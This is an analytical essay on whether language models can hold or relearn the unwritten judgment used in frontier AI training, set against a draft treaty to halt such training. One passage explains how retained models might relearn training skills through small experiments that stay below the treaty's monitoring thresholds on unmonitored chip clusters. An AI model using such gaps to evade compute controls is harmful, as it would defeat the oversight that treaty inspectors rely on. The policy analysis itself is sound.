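# Whether language models can carry the unwritten engineering judgment of frontier AI training

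## What the unwritten know-how of frontier training is, and why a halt raises the question

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, code and plans by predicting what comes next in a sequence. A handful of companies build the most capable ones in frontier training runs, which use thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Many of the methods are public, but the engineers also rely on judgment that they seldom write down. This engineering judgment is the ability to choose well among technical options before anyone knows the results. It includes knowing which warning signs to take seriously, which published advice to ignore, and when to stop a run that costs a great deal of money every hour.

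Whether existing models have this judgment, or could acquire it, depends partly on what a machine can learn from text. The question also matters for policy, because a halt to frontier training would send the engineers to other work while their models kept running.

### How a training run goes

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Engineers feed the model text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and an optimization procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really came next would have scored higher. The loss measures how badly the predictions are going. For N tokens:

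loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half scores 0.69 on it, and one that gives it a tenth scores 2.30. Perfect prediction would score zero. (Some researchers report the same quantity as log-perplexity.)

A lower loss does not always mean a more capable model. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, an open-source AI company, trained a small model named SmolLM3. It points out that training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because the next word is easier to predict, but that this does not make the model more capable.

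In a healthy training run, the loss falls smoothly. In an unstable one, it may jump suddenly, which is called a loss spike, and if it never recovers, the run has diverged. When the loss spikes, the engineer on duty can wait to see whether it comes back down. She can also return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the spike, and skip the data the model was training on when the trouble began. Or she can restart with a lower learning rate, which makes training safer but slower because each update moves the parameters less. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on changing training settings in the middle of a run, reports that Google's PaLM team went back about 100 steps and skipped data, while Meta's OPT team lowered the learning rate. For *K2-V2* (2025), an openly documented model, engineers rolled back only wide spikes and let narrow ones pass.

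The obvious automatic remedy for a loss spike is to skip tokens. In the experiments of *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), skipping as little as 0.2 percent of tokens removed the major spikes but consistently made training worse overall. Engineers also get little warning. On the runs in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the size of the gradient, a standard warning signal, was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike. The list of remedies is easy to memorize, but choosing one under pressure during a run is hard.

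Another everyday decision, made before the run starts, is the data mixture, meaning the shares of web text, code, mathematics and other sources in the training data. A larger share for one source leaves less for the others. Hugging Face's team began with a published recommendation of 25 percent code, from research that found code also improves a model's reasoning in ordinary language. Scores on English tests dropped significantly, so the team cut code to 10 percent. English scores were then no better than with no code at all, but the team kept the 10 percent because they wanted a model that could program. They had started from written advice but chose the final figure based on trials and their view of what the model was for.

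Trials of this sort are proxy runs, which are small training runs that engineers use to predict how a large one will behave. SmolLM3's full run took 384 chips nearly a month and covered 11 trillion tokens. The team's standard trial, a model of one billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens, took eight chips a day and a half. For questions about data they used the full three-billion-parameter model on 50 or 100 billion tokens, since results from a very small model can be misleading about a mixture that a larger one would absorb. Their rule of thumb was to drop a change that hurt at small scale and to be careful with one that helped, because the gain may not carry over. Deciding which trials are worth the compute also takes engineering judgment. The team ran more than 100, and trials and debugging together used 161,280 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

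### Codified and tacit knowledge

Little of this reasoning is published. Hugging Face's engineers write that reports show what worked, with "a bit of rosy retrospection". One of them, Tunstall, says in his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never make it into the final paper.

Economists and philosophers distinguish codified knowledge from tacit knowledge. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) defines codifiable knowledge as explicit rules and procedures that manuals, books and databases can easily transmit, and tacit knowledge as intuitive skills and insights that people find difficult to articulate. Codified knowledge is therefore whatever is already in papers, code, manuals or logs that others can read. Tacit knowledge shows in what skilled people do, and it includes both things nobody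 has written down and things nobody could easily write down. That difference matters a good deal when the learner is a language model, which learns from text. Ide also stresses that the two kinds of knowledge depend on each other. For example, "Lower the learning rate if the run is unstable" is a codified instruction, but following it takes judgment about what counts as unstable and how much lower to go.

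The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who built *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) around the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among thousands, for example, but cannot explain how. Something similar happens in model training. When Hugging Face's team changed the software that fed data to SmolLM3, the loss curve became noisier in a way that reminded them of a bug from years before, when their software had failed to shuffle text inside each batch. They checked and found that the new software was reading long documents straight through. They could then explain the bug, but it is harder to put into words why the curve had looked familiar.

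The sociologist Harry Collins, who had studied how laboratories copied one another's lasers, later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds by why it goes untold. Relational tacit knowledge could be told but isn't, because people keep secrets, are busy, or do not realize what a newcomer lacks. An example is a team's list of settings that it tried and dropped, which any member could type up in an afternoon but usually none does. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body and brain, as in riding a bicycle, where knowing the equations of balance does not help the rider. Training models is desk work and involves little of this, though recognizing at a glance whether a spike is harmless or dangerous comes close. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group and shifts with its conventions. Collins's cyclist needs it to ride in traffic, which depends on how drivers in that city behave. In a training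 team, it includes the shared sense of how large a gain in a proxy run must be before anyone believes it, or how much English performance the team will give up for better code. Newcomers learn it by taking part, which is why Collins regarded it as the real obstacle for machines.

A halt would affect different kinds of know-how at AI companies very differently, though they are often discussed together. Some of this know-how consists of secrets. At *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a March 2025 event at the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic's CEO spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Anyone who obtains those lines has the whole secret without needing any practice, and an archive could preserve it through a halt. Skill that comes from practice cannot be stolen this way. Hugging Face calls training a "learning-by-doing" discipline, in which a team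 that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year. People who stopped altogether would presumably lose some of their skill. Judgment shared by a team is even more fragile, because one person knows the data, another knows the chips, and a third remembers the last failure, so no single member has all of it after the team disbands.

### Why a halt raises the question

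Proposals to halt frontier training usually come from people who fear that AI far beyond human ability would escape human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that holds this view. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which might last for decades. It limits training by the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of a run's computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so Hugging Face's runs can be compared with the treaty's limits.

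| Computation in a training run | Rule in the draft | A run of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Hugging Face's standard proxy run, about 3 × 10²⁰ |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, listed methods only | SmolLM3's full run, about 2 × 10²³ |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | DeepSeek-V3, near the state of the art in August 2025, about 3 × 10²⁴ |

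A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. Where the treaty's technical body bans such research outright, nobody may fund, teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues argue that a cap on computation alone would become steadily less effective, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year.

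The draft treats expertise mainly as a help to inspectors, because the people who have it are few enough to interview and keep track of. It estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the group critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. It cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget. The draft ties breakout time, the time a rule-breaker would need to build superintelligence, to chips.

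Those head counts suggest a further argument for a halt, that scarce expertise would slow any restart. If a few hundred people have this judgment, and they can't practice or teach it for twenty years, a government that then broke the agreement would have the chips but nobody who knew how to use them well. Scholars have argued something similar about nuclear weapons. In Ide's economic model, novices acquire tacit knowledge only by working beside an expert, so a halt that ended these apprenticeships would stop the knowledge from being passed on.

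The scarcity of this expertise is open to dispute. Hugging Face's engineers think that two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Their view is compatible with Luan's, because he was talking about frontier work and they were talking about repeating what others had already done and described. But it does suggest that rare skills become fairly common within two years, at least while people keep publishing.

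The draft agreement deliberately lets retained models, those that stay available after a halt, keep running so that the world keeps their benefits. It could hardly ban them, because by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. A state that wants to leave the agreement must give twelve months' notice. MIRI's *Summary* explains that during this time the other parties may act to ensure that the state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. Inspectors can remove its chips, but copies of models are harder to find and remove because each fits on a few disks.

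In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much just by running. They warned that if a model could substantially automate AI development, a treaty would have to control the use of models as well as their training. Their judgment did not cover later models. If models retained during a halt can stand in for the missing experts, the halt does less to keep know-how scarce than the number of experts suggests.

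### Two opposed claims

On one view, models hold only codified knowledge. They learned mostly from public papers and code, so if the decisions that mattered were never published, more public text will not supply them. Asked how much code to include in the training data, such a model might fluently recommend the published 25 percent, with good references, and be wrong for the run at hand.

The opposite view is that models can rebuild the judgment. Its written traces are incomplete but very numerous. They include configuration files, bug reports, training logs and thousands of papers that each omit something different, and a model that has read them all may pick up regularities that no single author stated. Models can also run experiments. Hugging Face's engineers say that reasoning alone does not tell them what will work and that they find out by running trials, so human judgment is partly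 a record of experiments too. Engineers also keep writing more of the know-how down. The Hugging Face playbook recorded a good deal of previously unwritten experience, which the next generation of models can read.

The second view contains three claims of different strength, and evidence for one may be no evidence for the others.

The strongest claim is that a model already has this judgment. Shown the loss curve after the jump, it would choose between waiting and rolling back as well as a veteran would, with no trial and no special briefing. If so, the expertise survives in the model's parameters, and no limit on new training would affect it.

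A more modest claim is that a model *can infer* this know-how. Given the logs, the code and several conflicting reports, it would work out what they omit, such as why one team skipped data where another lowered the learning rate. This requires that the documents survive and contain enough clues, and an arbitrary secret may leave none.

The last version is that a model *can relearn it by trial*. Working as an agent, it runs code, reads the resulting errors and scores, and learns by practice as the engineers did. This requires chips, so the treaty's thresholds matter. A test of one code share on the scale that Hugging Face used takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, well under the reporting threshold. Half a dozen tests would cross it if inspectors counted them as a single search, and the research restrictions might forbid them in any case. Even if forbidden, the tests could be hard to detect, because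 the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 high-end chips unmonitored, and such a cluster can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. Loss spikes are harder to study by trial, because instabilities become more frequent as runs grow, and a small run may never show the failure that the engineer of a large one has to recognize.

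## Arguments from philosophy and the history of technology

Philosophers and sociologists have offered arguments for and against the claim that language models can carry unwritten engineering judgment. The history of technology is also relevant, because scientists have several times tried to rebuild a difficult device from documents, with mixed results.

### What people never put into words

Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge, one of which only members of a group can acquire. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he applies this idea to language models and objects to the common description of their training data as the sum of human knowledge, since the internet holds only what people have put there. People learn most of what they know by socialization, which means growing into a group through talk and shared activity, first in a family,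 then at school, then in a profession. On his account, a model misses the family stage entirely and gets the later stages only to the extent that those groups write about themselves online.

Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that new scientific knowledge starts as conversation inside small, closed groups of experts, and that writing comes later and covers only part of it. Their evidence is an earlier study in which Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they all declined to follow it up. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the paper cited the same few people, and it was a type of anti-relativity paper that their field had stopped reading. Physicists seldom publish criteria like these,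 and newcomers learn them from colleagues. Engineers make a similar judgment when they decide which of a thousand published training tricks deserves a proxy run.

Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria, because work that experts ignore presumably leaves a faint statistical mark. But they argue that physicists would not want to rely on such a measure, since it would also reject every radical idea at the outset, when nobody has yet written about it. This objection is fair if the task is to recognize radical new ideas, but it has less force for a team restarting frontier training after a halt, which would mostly need to get back to where the field had stopped. A statistical sense of what experts ignored would be quite useful for that.

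Their argument about timing also changes if frontier training halts. They say that much tacit knowledge eventually gets into print, but by then the experts have moved on and developed new unwritten knowledge, so a model that learns from print is always behind. During a halt, little new know-how would develop, and the existing stock of unwritten knowledge would shrink as people wrote it down or forgot it.

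Collins and Thorne object that the model lacks access to experts' talk, but they do not rule out that a machine could learn from it. They count emails and text messages as conversation once the people involved know each other. They can also imagine placing a model inside an expert community, to learn as Collins did in 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, though they think it would still lack, as he does, the general apprenticeship in physics that comes first. A training team presumably types much of its talk, and a company could keep that record, though the public would not see it.

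In April 2025 Collins and Thorne also tested 20 models on a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a game-show contestant picks one of three boxes, one of which hides a car and the others goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch, which doubles the chance of winning the car. Collins and Thorne asked whether the contestant should switch if the game took place after an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended switching. The ten people whose answers the researchers counted all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. Collins and Thorne conclude that models repeat settled discussion and fail when a question has a twist that nobody has written about.

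A single puzzle is thin support for so broad a claim, and the models are now well out of date. The same paper also includes an awkward result. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser found that ChatGPT still applied the standard answer when the doors were glass and the contestant could see the car. ChatGPT later got this right, and Collins and Thorne suppose that it had picked up the online discussion. But Collins then invented a version with solid doors in which the goats defecate on their way in, and ChatGPT handled that perfectly too. Collins and Thorne admit that they are still puzzled by how it did so.

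Another failure they discuss seems more relevant to engineering. A model given an altered version of a famous problem may overlook the change and answer the original. Nikhil Anand asked GPT-4o for the probability that a *dead* cat, shut in a box with a nuclear isotope, would be alive a day later. It answered 50 percent, as if the cat had started out alive, as in Schrödinger's thought experiment. An engineer reading a training log often has to notice one odd detail in a familiar setting. A model with the same weakness would recommend the standard remedy for an atypical loss spike.

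Some AI researchers also doubt that human text is enough. David Silver and Richard Sutton, who both helped to develop reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating human data can make a system competent at many tasks but is unlikely to take it beyond what people already know. They propose that agents learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, rather than by joining human conversation as Collins would have them do. Their argument counts against the claim that a model already has an engineer's judgment, but supports the claim that it could learn that judgment by trial.

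### What a good predictor has to work out

The case for the models starts from the way they learn. Over a large body of text, a model's average loss has two parts:

average loss = H + D

Here H is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor, and D is the extra penalty for differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Training can reduce only D. The true probabilities depend on what the writers were looking at and how they decided, so a model that captures some of this will predict their words better.

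Training can reward a language model for learning a rule that the text follows but never states. Suppose a team always rolls back after a wide loss spike and waits out a narrow one, as the engineers of K2-V2 did, but its log records only the action taken. Half the spikes are wide. A model that has not learned the rule can only give each action a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 at that point in the log. A model that has learned the rule, and guesses the width correctly from nearby entries nine times in ten, can give 90% probability to the action that matches its guess, for an average loss of 0.33.

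Unwritten judgment can also be inferred from many documents read together. If a hundred reports each give a model's size and learning rate without explaining the choice, a reader might see that teams choose lower rates for larger models, even if no author mentions the pattern. A language model can read nearly all of this literature, whereas human engineers read a small part of it.

A machine also doesn't have to acquire a skill the way people do. Collins recalls the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that chess grandmasters see the board as a whole, in a way nobody can fully explain, and predicted that no computer would ever beat one. Computers won by calculating moves. Dreyfus may have been right about how grandmasters think, but his prediction did not follow from that. Collins holds that "language contains practice", meaning that people who immerse themselves deeply enough in a group's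 talk can pass as members when the members question them, even if they have never done the work. If that is right, being excluded from the group's conversation limits a model more than lacking hands does.

This argument has limits. Logs and training reports make up a tiny share of all text, so understanding them does little to reduce a model's average loss, and training may use the model's capacity for other text. A more serious problem is that a model trained to predict papers learns what people write in papers. Hugging Face's engineers admitted to some rosy retrospection in such reports, and a perfect predictor would reproduce it. To predict how engineers will describe a run, a model needs some understanding of runs, but it also needs to learn what engineers leave out, and the training objective does not reward predicting what happened over predicting what they wrote.

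### Budding's argument that models have tacit knowledge

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the philosopher Céline Budding (2025) argues that language models hold rules tacitly and do not only match strings of words they have seen. Budding starts from a definition of tacit knowledge that another philosopher, Martin Davies, proposed in 1990 for neural networks, which include language models.

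Davies placed tacit knowledge of a rule between explicit knowledge, which is stronger, and mere conformity, which is weaker. A system has *explicit* knowledge when the rule sits in a database or program that the system consults, as when it looks up the statement "Paris is the capital of France". A system merely *conforms* to a rule when its behavior fits the rule, whatever happens inside. We learn little from conformity, because a network that can distinguish cats from dogs may fit a rule about pointed ears and a rule about slit pupils equally well. A system has *tacit* knowledge of a rule when it does not store the rule as a statement, but the rule correctly describes an internal structure that causes the system's behavior.

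Davies set three constraints that a system must meet. Budding explains them using an imaginary network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin".

**Semantic description** requires the inputs and outputs to mean something, so that an observer can group them by meaning. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" belong together because both depend on the same fact. Language models meet this constraint easily because their inputs and outputs are words.

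**Causal systematicity** requires the network's inner workings to follow the same grouping. One mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor, must produce "Paris" from all the Eiffel Tower sentences, and another must produce "Berlin" from all the Brandenburg Gate sentences. A network that had memorized every sentence separately would give the same answers but fail this constraint. An experimenter can tell the two networks apart because altering the common factor for the Eiffel Tower changes every answer about it, whereas altering one memorized link changes only one answer.

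**Syntactic structure.** The network's representations of sentences about the same fact must share a physical feature that steers them to the shared mechanism ("syntactic" here doesn't refer to grammar). Davies thought that neural networks fail this condition because they represent a word as a pattern of activity over many units, and the pattern shifts with context. For example, "coffee" has a different pattern in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee". Without a feature common to every case, he saw nothing to guarantee a common mechanism, so he denied that such networks could have tacit knowledge.

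Budding answers by relaxing the last constraint. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Budding argues that similarity is enough. If sentences about the Eiffel Tower get similar lists and the network then treats them alike, they don't need to share the identical feature that Davies required. The argument therefore depends on experiments that test whether the network does treat them alike.

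Budding relies mainly on a 2022 study of GPT-J, an early language model, by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They scrambled the network's activity until it lost a correct answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. Next they rewrote the part that seemed to hold a fact, for instance so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if the edits had altered a common factor.

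Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary, and gives reasons for caution. Some edits failed to spread or spread too far. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits at other places in the network worked about as well, so the method may not show where a fact is stored. GPT-J is also an old model, though Budding thinks it reasonable to expect that newer, better models qualify too.

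Even if Budding is right, the result concerns something different from what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge. Polanyi was writing about people who cannot tell what they know. Davies defines tacit knowledge by how a system stores a rule, whether or not anyone has written the rule down. A language model can therefore have tacit knowledge, in Davies's sense, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, even though that fact is codified in guidebooks.

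Budding's argument supports the claim that models can hold a rule and apply it to sentences they have not seen. That would have to be true for models to know things engineers never wrote down, since a network that had only memorized sentences could not go beyond what engineers wrote down. But the argument does not show that models have such knowledge. One could test for a similar rule in engineering judgment by finding whatever in a model links wide loss spikes to rolling back to an earlier checkpoint, altering it, and checking whether the model's advice changes across differently worded cases. Even a model that passed might be consistently applying the wrong rule.

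In 1970, the philosopher W. V. Quine raised the related problem of how anyone could tell which set of rules guides a speaker's behavior when several sets may fit it equally well. Budding answers that experimenters can look inside a network and interfere with it. Someone with only the published record of past training runs cannot do that to the runs.

### The failures nobody publishes

Suppose that three teams publish successful training runs of similar models, with learning rates of 1e-4, 2e-4 and 3e-4. (The notation 1e-4 means 0.0001.) Other teams had runs that diverged and did not report them. A reader wants to know the stability limit, the rate above which training diverges. Perhaps the limit is 4e-4, just above the highest published rate, or perhaps it is 1e-3, more than three times that rate. The rule for updating beliefs on evidence, Bayes' theorem, gives the odds between the two:

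P(4e-4 | record) / P(1e-3 | record) = [P(record | 4e-4) / P(record | 1e-3)] × [P(4e-4) / P(1e-3)]

The last ratio is what the reader believed before seeing the record. The middle ratio compares how likely the record is under each limit. It equals one because all three runs would have succeeded under either limit, so her belief does not change. More published runs at 3e-4 or below would not help her, and neither would greater intelligence. A single trial at 6e-4 would help, because the run would diverge if the limit is 4e-4 and train normally if it is 1e-3.

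In practice the reader may be able to do a little better, because the absence of high learning rates from published papers can itself be evidence. Suppose one team in five tries 6e-4 first. If the limit is 4e-4, those attempts diverge, the teams switch to a lower rate, and papers report only low rates. If the limit is 1e-3, the attempts succeed and some get published. The chance that three papers would all report low rates is then 0.8³, or about one half, so seeing only low rates in three papers favors the lower limit by only about two to one. With thirty papers the chance falls to about 1 in 800, and seeing only low rates becomes strong evidence for the lower limit.

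But this works only if the reader knows how often teams try high rates, and nobody publishes that either. It also assumes that the teams choose independently. If they all copied 3e-4 from one well-known paper, thirty papers would be no more evidence than one. Missing failures therefore limit what anyone can infer from the record, though the limit depends on how well the reader knows the habits of the people who wrote it. Models may have learned some of those habits from published discussions of research. Only experiments can show whether they use that knowledge to infer what documents omit.

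### Building a laser from papers

In 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at ordinary atmospheric pressure, soon known as the TEA laser. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how seven British laboratories learned to build it. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited one with a working laser, telephoned it, or exchanged staff with it. One group outside his sample built what seemed to them an exact copy, could not get it to work, and gave up.

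Collins explains one of the reasons in his *Q&A* with Physics Today. A builder who had only the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long. A long lead has high inductance, so it resists the sudden rush of current that the laser needs. Builders who had visited a working laser knew to mount the capacitor in a frame close to the electrode. Collins and Thorne point out that these builders could copy the arrangement without understanding inductance. People later explained the difference in terms of inductance and wrote it down, so a language model can now read about it.

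The builders often withheld knowledge deliberately because they were competing. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what people publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who did not know what to ask learned little. Secrets of this kind are more like the few valuable lines of code at AI companies than like knowing how to ride a bicycle.

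Sometimes the information that did get through was misleading. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British laboratory found the machining impossible. Another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the lack of cooperation wasted perhaps six months and £2,000. Someone had to try a rough electrode to discover that the precision was unnecessary, since no one could have learned this from the equations.

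His finding is narrower than people sometimes claim. He studied a handful of laboratories in the first years after the announcement, when the literature was young and its authors wrote mainly to claim priority. By 1974 an unusually detailed article had appeared with scale drawings and part numbers, although an American laboratory trying to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. He also allows that someone might reinvent the laser without reading anything. A British government laboratory and a French one had built a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians did.

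### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that designers' tacit knowledge is crucial. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been uninvented, and anyone who wanted them back would partly have to reinvent them. They were responding to the common claim that disarmament is futile because nobody can uninvent the bomb. Their argument is the closest precedent for the hope that a long halt to frontier training would make its expertise scarce.

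The definition of tacit knowledge quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* covers both what nobody has written down and what perhaps nobody can. An archivist could preserve some of this knowledge by interviewing designers before they retired, but only apprentices could preserve what the designers cannot put into words.

The historical evidence comes from states that tried to copy the first American atomic bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts that a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, but they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. British scientists had worked on the American project, yet Britain's copy also took longer than the original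 and came out significantly different.

These delays reflect more than a lack of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge took a massive effort of its own. No one can say how much of the four years went to building industry and how much to learning skills that the documents lacked. Still, even with a detailed description, a capable team plainly had to learn the work for itself, and it did so within a few years and without American teachers.

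MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American design laboratories. By the 1990s the laboratories had design programs of up to a million lines, but the designers insisted that these did not remove the need for human judgment. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and their number was shrinking fast. The draft AI treaty likewise concerns a critical group small enough to list by name. The designers' view deserves some caution, since people whose jobs depend on their judgment have reason to think it irreplaceable. MacKenzie and Spinardi also wrote that nothing in their research ruled out a crude device, made reasonably quickly by people willing to take short cuts.

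### The Nth Country Experiment

From 1964 to 1967, the Livermore laboratory ran an experiment that points the other way. It tested whether a country with no nuclear experience, the "Nth country", could design a nuclear weapon from public information. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* quotes declassified documents that describe the aim as seeing whether a few capable physicists with access only to unclassified technology could produce "a credible weapon design". Livermore chose three physicists with recent doctorates because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. The laboratory's experts apparently judged the resulting design credible, but the documents are heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot check that verdict.

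In under three years, three physicists new to the field produced a design that, on MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, should have required a community of masters. The experiment suggests that general scientific skill and a good library can replace a good deal of specialized design experience. But the physicists had doctorates, and with them the general apprenticeship in physics that Collins considers essential. They also produced the design only on paper. They did not have to make the materials, machine the parts or test the device, which are the stages at which the laser builders and the Soviet engineers lost time. The experiment therefore leaves open how much more a team would need to get a working result.

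### Relearning without hands

None of these histories includes a permanent loss. Skilled people who tried to recover a technology that others had already made generally succeeded, and what they lacked at the start delayed them by months for the laser and at most a few years for the bomb. They also knew that the technology could work, whereas the Canadians had built their laser despite assurances that the principle could not possibly work. A halt to frontier training would not erase that kind of knowledge. People would remember that models of a certain size had worked, and the models would still exist as evidence.

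All of the relearners, however, were trained scientists, and it is not clear that a language model counts as one. MacKenzie and Spinardi remark that a person off the street who has read a lot of science will at first fail at a delicate experiment if given only written instructions. That might describe a model in a laser laboratory, which would know the equations for the electrodes but could not handle the tools.

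The comparison fits AI training less well because so little of the work is manual. Engineers write code and configuration files, and the results come back as numbers, error messages and logs, which a model can also read. The crucial fact about the laser was the position of a capacitor, which no document mentioned, whereas the corresponding fact about a training run is often a line in a file. Someone does have to replace failed chips and cables, but that person need not know how to stabilize a run. The model's lack of a body probably matters less than whether the file survives and whether anyone lets the model see it.

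A model might lack the chance to learn from failure. The laser builders could build a device that did not work, go back to look at one that did, and try again. A retained model with no chips for experiments would be more like the three physicists at Livermore, who could produce a plan that experts found credible but could not learn what was wrong with it. If it had chips only for small runs, it could relearn whatever those runs reveal.

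However, a model can draw on more sources than any laser builder could. In eight of the 21 possible pairs among Collins's seven British laboratories, the laboratories did not know of each other's work on the laser, and they arranged no new contacts when he told them. A model that has read what all the rival teams published can at least compare what they disclosed, but it cannot supply information that every team kept back.

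The argument for uninvention also depends on people retiring and dying, whereas anyone with a model's file can keep it and copy it. If Budding is right that models hold rules in working structures, then whatever share of the engineers' judgment a retained model has on the day of a halt will still be there, unchanged, twenty years later. By then, most of the engineers who could have told its good advice from its bad would have retired or died.

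## What public reports say about instabilities and data mixtures, and what they omit

What engineers have published limits how much a language model could have learned about these decisions by reading. They have published a good deal about instabilities, including records of failures. They have also published many methods and a few exact recipes for data mixtures, but they seldom explain their choices.

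### The OPT-175B logbook

In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced that the company was also releasing all its notes on the model's development, including the full logbook. According to *OPT-175B*, a short web note about the run, the logbook is 114 pages long and records the work of the on-call engineers who kept about a thousand chips training between November 2021 and January 2022. The note estimates that the job was running for only 52 to 59 percent of that time.

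Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and, they estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. The loss also diverged repeatedly. Each time, the engineers lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint, which they chose by watching the loss-scaling factor and the size of the last layer's activations, the numbers it outputs. Training in 16-bit arithmetic can round small gradients to zero, so the software multiplies the loss by the scaling factor to prevent this and lowers the factor when numbers overflow. When the run diverged, the factor fell abruptly to zero and the activations rose sharply, so the team picked checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank.

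Engineers usually learn this rule of thumb from experience, but it is now public. Zhang and colleagues also list attempts that failed. They switched to a simpler optimizer, but progress stalled and they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor fixed some divergences but not others. So the complaint that nobody publishes failures was already partly wrong in 2022.

The paper explains less about why the team made its choices. Learning rates fall steadily with model size, from 6e-4 for the smallest model to 0.8e-4 for one with 66 billion parameters, but the largest model has a higher rate, 1.2e-4. The description of the training setup doesn't explain why. The team also dropped parts of a public text collection because they made gradients spike in a smaller model or because the team "otherwise deemed" them unsuitable, but the paper doesn't say which parts were dropped for which reason. The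 team took most of its settings from OpenAI's GPT-3 to reduce the risk of instability, so its model and GPT-3 are not independent evidence that those settings are safe.

### Detectors, restarts and rollbacks

The fullest recent records come from the K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. For *K2-V2*, the team wrote down its distinction between narrow and wide spikes as a test that software can apply. The software looks at the last few steps and restarts the run only if two conditions hold:

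lowest loss in the window > floor, and highest loss in the window > peak

The first condition screens out a single bad step, because the loss would have fallen back below the floor afterward. The second screens out a loss that is slightly high but steady. A more sensitive version of the test only messages the engineers.

*K2-Horizon*, the team's later report on six newer models, gives the actual numbers for automatic restarts. Every half hour, the software checks for ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97, at least one of them above 1.2. If it finds them, it restarts the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble. The team saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps. These thresholds only suit a particular run at a particular stage. The largest model's loss averaged 0.88 before the team changed its training data and 1.10 just afterwards. With the old thresholds, ordinary training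 after the change would have met the first condition all the time, and one noisy step above 1.2 would have triggered a restart. An engineer who copies this test therefore has to set the thresholds from her own run.

To count spikes afterwards, the team used a measure that adjusts to each run:

z = (loss − recent median loss) / (1.4826 × typical distance from that median)

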